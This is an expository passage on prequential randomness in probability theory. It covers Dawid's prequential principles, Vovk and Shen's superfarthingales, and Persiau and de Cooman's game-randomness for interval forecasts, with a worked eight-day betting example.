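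It is not clear what a weather forecaster would have forecast in situations that never occurred. He uses satellite pictures and air pressure as well as the list of wet and dry days, and different weather would have come with different pictures. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen (2008) describe how one would have to find his forecast after some other sequence: wait for his first forecast, change the first day's weather, let nature and the forecaster continue, change the second day's weather, and so on. They consider this procedure philosophically questionable. Yet all the definitions in the earlier sections test a path against a complete forecasting system, which includes such forecasts. Persiau asked why the randomness of a path should depend on them.

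### Dawid's prequential principle

In 1984 Dawid proposed that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts he made and the outcomes that followed. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, call this the *weak prequential principle* and describe a reasonable-looking test that violates it. The test compares the frequency of rain with the probabilities that the forecaster's distribution, before he had seen any weather, gave to rain on each day.

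For example, two forecasters both say 0.5 on the first day. The day is dry, and both say 0.3 on every later day. If the first day had been wet, the first forecaster would still have said 0.3 on every later day, but the second would have said 0.9. At the start, the probability of rain on any later day was therefore 0.3 for the first forecaster and ½·0.3 + ½·0.9 = 0.6 for the second. If it then rains on 30% of days, the first forecaster passes the test and the second fails, although both made the same forecasts about the same weather. Significance levels generally have the same defect, because they depend on the probabilities of weather that did not occur.

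Dawid and Vovk also state a *strong* principle. If the weather follows the forecaster's own distribution, a good test should behave in a known way whatever that distribution is. Calibration satisfies this principle, by Dawid's theorem of 1982. So does a test that adds up p(1 − p) over the forecasts p until the sum reaches some large number B. If the forecasts stay uncertain enough for the sum to keep growing, the total error up to that day, divided by √B, is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

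Betting fits both principles well. Dawid and Vovk use the name *farthingale* for the capital of a gambler who hears each forecast, bets at that price and then sees the outcome. They suggest 1 divided by her highest capital so far as a measure of how badly the forecasts fit. If she has ever held 1,000 times her starting capital, the measure is at most 0.001. Small values are evidence against the forecaster, as in a significance test.

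### Vovk and Shen's two definitions for exact forecasts

Dawid gave the first definition of randomness for a sequence of forecasts and outcomes in a 1985 article. The definition used selection rules, so Ville's objection applied to it. In the same article he briefly suggested using betting strategies instead, and Vovk and Shen worked out the details.

They consider an infinite sequence of forecasts and outcomes (p₁, x₁, p₂, x₂, ...), which we can call a *prequential path*. Sceptic's strategy V assigns a capital to every finite record of forecasts and outcomes. It is a *superfarthingale* if

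p·V(v, p, 1) + (1 − p)·V(v, p, 0) ≤ V(v)

for every record v and every p between 0 and 1. A supermartingale has to satisfy this inequality only for the one price that the forecasting system gives in each situation. A superfarthingale has to satisfy it for every price, because Sceptic does not know what the forecaster will say next. In return, she hears his forecast before she bets. A prequential path is *unpredictable* if every lower semicomputable superfarthingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative stays bounded on it.

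In Vovk and Shen's second definition, a prequential path is *typical* if some precise forecasting system makes these forecasts along the path and the outcomes pass every Martin-Löf test for that system, even when the test has access to the whole system. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent. Betting against a forecaster therefore leads to rejection exactly when the outcomes would also lead us to reject every probability measure that could have produced his forecasts.

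The word "some" is essential. Suppose that the forecaster says 1/2 on the first day, and after that 2/3 if the previous day was wet and 1/3 if it was dry. The weather can then be read from the complete list of his forecasts, since Tuesday's forecast reveals Monday's outcome. One system gives this same list whatever the weather, and a test with access to that system rejects every path that could have led to the list. The system that follows the rule contains no information about the actual weather, and typical paths pass all tests against it. This problem does not arise for Sceptic, because she hears Tuesday's forecast only after Monday is over.

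One half of the equivalence uses Ville's argument that a gambler's capital seldom becomes large at fair prices. For the other half, Vovk and Shen find the price of a ticket that pays 1 if a condition on both forecasts and outcomes holds. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if tomorrow's forecast probability of rain is below 0.3 and it rains. A capital of 0.3 is enough to secure this payoff whatever the forecast is. If the forecast p is below 0.3, Sceptic buys a ticket on rain for p, and otherwise she needs nothing. For conditions that cover many days, Vovk and Shen work backwards and at each step take the largest price that any forecast could lead to. The result is the largest probability that any forecasting system gives to the condition.

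Their conference paper left open whether betting and probability agree in this way for all ordinary events when algorithms are not involved. *Prequential probability* (2009), a later article with the same short title as Dawid and Vovk's, proves that they do for a wide class of events that includes all the ordinary ones. Shen and Vovk's *Prequential randomness and probability* (2010), the journal version of the work on randomness, contains both results.

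### Eight days of betting

De Cooman and De Bock abandoned their 2016 prequential draft, but their 2021 article still called the prequential approach their eventual goal. Persiau later took up the idea, and *Imprecision in Martingale-Theoretic Prequential Randomness* (Persiau and de Cooman, 2023) replaced Vovk and Shen's exact forecasts with intervals.

Suppose Sceptic believes the weather tends to persist. If it rained yesterday, she buys half a ticket on rain for each unit of her capital, at a price equal to the upper end of today's interval. If yesterday was dry, she sells half a ticket for each unit, at the lower end. She does not bet on the first day, or when the forecast is [0,1].

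| Day | Forecast | Sceptic's bet | Weather | Her capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.3, 0.5] | none | wet | 1 |
| 2 | [0.4, 0.6] | buys at 0.6 | wet | 1.2 |
| 3 | [0.5, 0.8] | buys at 0.8 | wet | 1.32 |
| 4 | [0.6, 0.8] | buys at 0.8 | dry | 0.792 |
| 5 | [0.4, 0.6] | sells at 0.4 | dry | 0.950 |
| 6 | [0, 1] | none | dry | 0.950 |
| 7 | [0.2, 0.4] | sells at 0.2 | dry | 1.045 |
| 8 | [0.4, 0.5] | sells at 0.4 | dry | 1.255 |

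On day 4, for instance, she has 1.32 and buys 0.66 tickets at 0.8 each, for a total of 0.528. The day is dry, so she loses the 0.528. The eight intervals in the table are enough to work out her capital.

A gain of a quarter does not prove the forecaster wrong, but the same bets would make Sceptic rich if the forecaster kept saying [0.4, 0.6] while 80% of days had the same weather as the day before. If he says [0.7, 0.9] after wet days and [0.1, 0.3] after dry ones, her strategy loses about 8% a day.

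### Game-randomness

Write v for a finite record of intervals and outcomes, and U_I for the upper expectation that belongs to the interval I. In Persiau and de Cooman's version, a strategy F is a superfarthingale if

U_I(F(v, I, ·)) ≤ F(v)

for every record v and every interval I that the forecaster might announce next, where F(v, I, ·) is the gamble that pays Sceptic's next capital. It is a *test* superfarthingale if it starts at 1 and never goes negative.

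*A prequential path of interval forecasts and outcomes is game-random if every lower semicomputable test superfarthingale stays bounded on it and no outcome occurs that the forecaster had declared impossible.*

A forecaster who says exactly 0 declares rain impossible, and one who says exactly 1 declares dry weather impossible. Unlike Vovk and Shen, Persiau and de Cooman keep Sceptic's capital finite when an outcome declared impossible occurs, and they exclude such paths by definition. This is stricter than the rule de Cooman and De Bock chose for forecasting systems in 2021. Under that rule the path 1000... is random for the constant forecast 0, but the same forecasts and outcomes are not game-random.

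The ends of the intervals must also be fractions. An algorithm can read a fraction in full but a general real number only to some accuracy, so allowing real ends would require a more involved definition of lower semicomputable strategies. Persiau and de Cooman show that this restriction loses nothing essential for Martin-Löf randomness. Every computable forecasting system that never forecasts exactly 0 or 1 has the same random paths as some slightly wider system whose interval ends are fractions that an algorithm can compute exactly. The widening shrinks so quickly that Sceptic can cover the worse prices from a reserve, much as she did when Forecaster refused to trade at the ends of his interval.

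### When the two notions agree

If a prequential path is game-random, its outcomes are Martin-Löf random for *every* forecasting system with rational ends that makes these forecasts along the path, whether or not the system is computable. Suppose a strategy T succeeds against one of these systems. Sceptic can turn T into a superfarthingale by raising her capital to T's level only as far as the interval just announced allows. On this path, the forecaster announces exactly the intervals T was designed for, so Sceptic's capital can always match T's, and the path is not game-random.

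The converse needs an algorithm that computes the system's intervals exactly. If there is one, Sceptic can work out each forecast for herself. Any superfarthingale then becomes an ordinary strategy against the system, because hearing the forecasts tells her nothing new. Together, the two directions give the main theorem:

*If an algorithm computes the rational ends of a system's intervals exactly and no forecast is exactly 0 or 1, a path is Martin-Löf random for the system exactly when the path and its forecasts are game-random.*

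If two such systems make the same forecasts along a path, the path is therefore random for both or for neither, even if the systems differ everywhere else. For systems of this kind, Martin-Löf randomness already satisfies Dawid's weak principle.

Without such an algorithm, the converse can fail. Take a path that is Martin-Löf random for the constant forecast 1/2, and let a forecaster who knows the path say [0, 1/2] before every 1 and [1/2, 1] before every 0. Each interval contains 1/2, so the path is also Martin-Löf random for a system that makes these forecasts. But a Sceptic who hears them can double her capital every day by staking all of it on 1 when the forecast is [0, 1/2] and on 0 when it is [1/2, 1]. After twenty days she has more than a million times her starting capital.

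The switching system, which uses a hidden coin to choose between two forecasts, fails in the same way, because it has the same random paths as an interval only if Sceptic cannot see those forecasts. Game-randomness is also a demanding standard for a human forecaster. His forecasts depend on information that is not in the list of wet and dry days, so in general no algorithm can compute them from that list, and Sceptic may use any information they reveal.

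### Which properties carry over

Some results become stronger in the prequential setting. For forecasting systems, each computable system without forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 has a universal strategy, whereas in the prequential setting a single superfarthingale is universal for all forecasters at once. The usual method of trimming and combining all strategies still works, because trimming a strategy to respect Forecaster's prices requires only the interval he has just announced.

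The universal strategy also shows that every sequence of rational interval forecasts is game-random with some path. As in the existence proof for forecasting systems, one can always choose an outcome that does not increase the strategy's capital. If the forecast is exactly 0 or 1, one can choose the outcome the forecaster is certain of.

For the frequency theorem, De Cooman and De Bock had to assume that varying forecasts come from a computable system, but Persiau and de Cooman assume nothing about where the forecasts come from. Their selection rules may also use the day's forecast, so a critic can select the days on which the forecaster says [0.2, 0.4]. If the path is game-random and there are infinitely many such days, the frequency of rain on them stays within [0.2, 0.4] up to an error that tends to zero. The proof uses the same kind of betting strategy as for forecasting systems, at the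 prices the forecaster announces each day.

Widening the intervals of a forecasting system preserves randomness, because it only takes bets away from Sceptic. In the prequential setting, widening can destroy randomness, because the wider intervals can also give her information about the outcomes. In the example with [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1], the path is game-random with the constant forecast 1/2, but not with the wider intervals, which reveal each outcome. Persiau and de Cooman prove that widening preserves randomness if an algorithm computes the wider intervals exactly from the outcomes so far.

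Their own example suggests that this condition would remain in a future version with real-valued ends, although they expected it to disappear. Suppose Sceptic buys 3/4 − q tickets per unit of capital when the upper end q is below 3/4, and sells p − 1/4 tickets per unit when the lower end p is above 1/4. These stakes vary continuously with the interval, so an algorithm can handle real ends too. On the path in the example, this strategy multiplies her capital by 1.125 every day.

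The same example bears on another question in Persiau and de Cooman's conclusion. For constant intervals, a path is random exactly when it is random for some compatible precise system. They wondered whether a path with interval forecasts might likewise be game-random exactly when some exact probabilities inside the intervals make it game-random. The direction from exact probabilities to intervals fails, because 1/2 lies inside every interval in the example and makes the path game-random, while the intervals do not. The other direction is a real question, and the hidden-coin argument that settled it for forecasting systems does not work here, because Sceptic hears every result.

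### The version with tests

By 2023 Persiau and de Cooman had a test-based definition for rational intervals, but they left it out of the conference paper for lack of space. A longer article, *Imprecision in martingale- and test-theoretic prequential randomness*, appeared in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*. The MaRDI portal dates it to 24 July 2024.

The ordinary tests for intervals limit the upper probability of a set of situations, which one calculates from the forecasting system. A prequential test has no forecasting system. Vovk and Shen's method of pricing tickets suggests an alternative, in which each set contains records of both forecasts and outcomes, and its price is the largest that any sequence of intervals could lead to. For example, take the set of all records in which the forecaster gives an upper end of at most 0.3 on each of the first ten days and all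 ten days are wet. A ticket on this set costs 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. Sceptic stakes the whole amount on rain every day and multiplies it by at least 10/3 each time, so after ten wet days she has at least the 1 she owes. If the forecaster gives a higher upper end on any of these days, the record leaves the set and she owes nothing.

Persiau's 2024 thesis extends both prequential definitions to credal sets, so that they cover any finite number of possible outcomes. The same sequences of forecasts and outcomes are again random under the definition by bets and the definition by tests.
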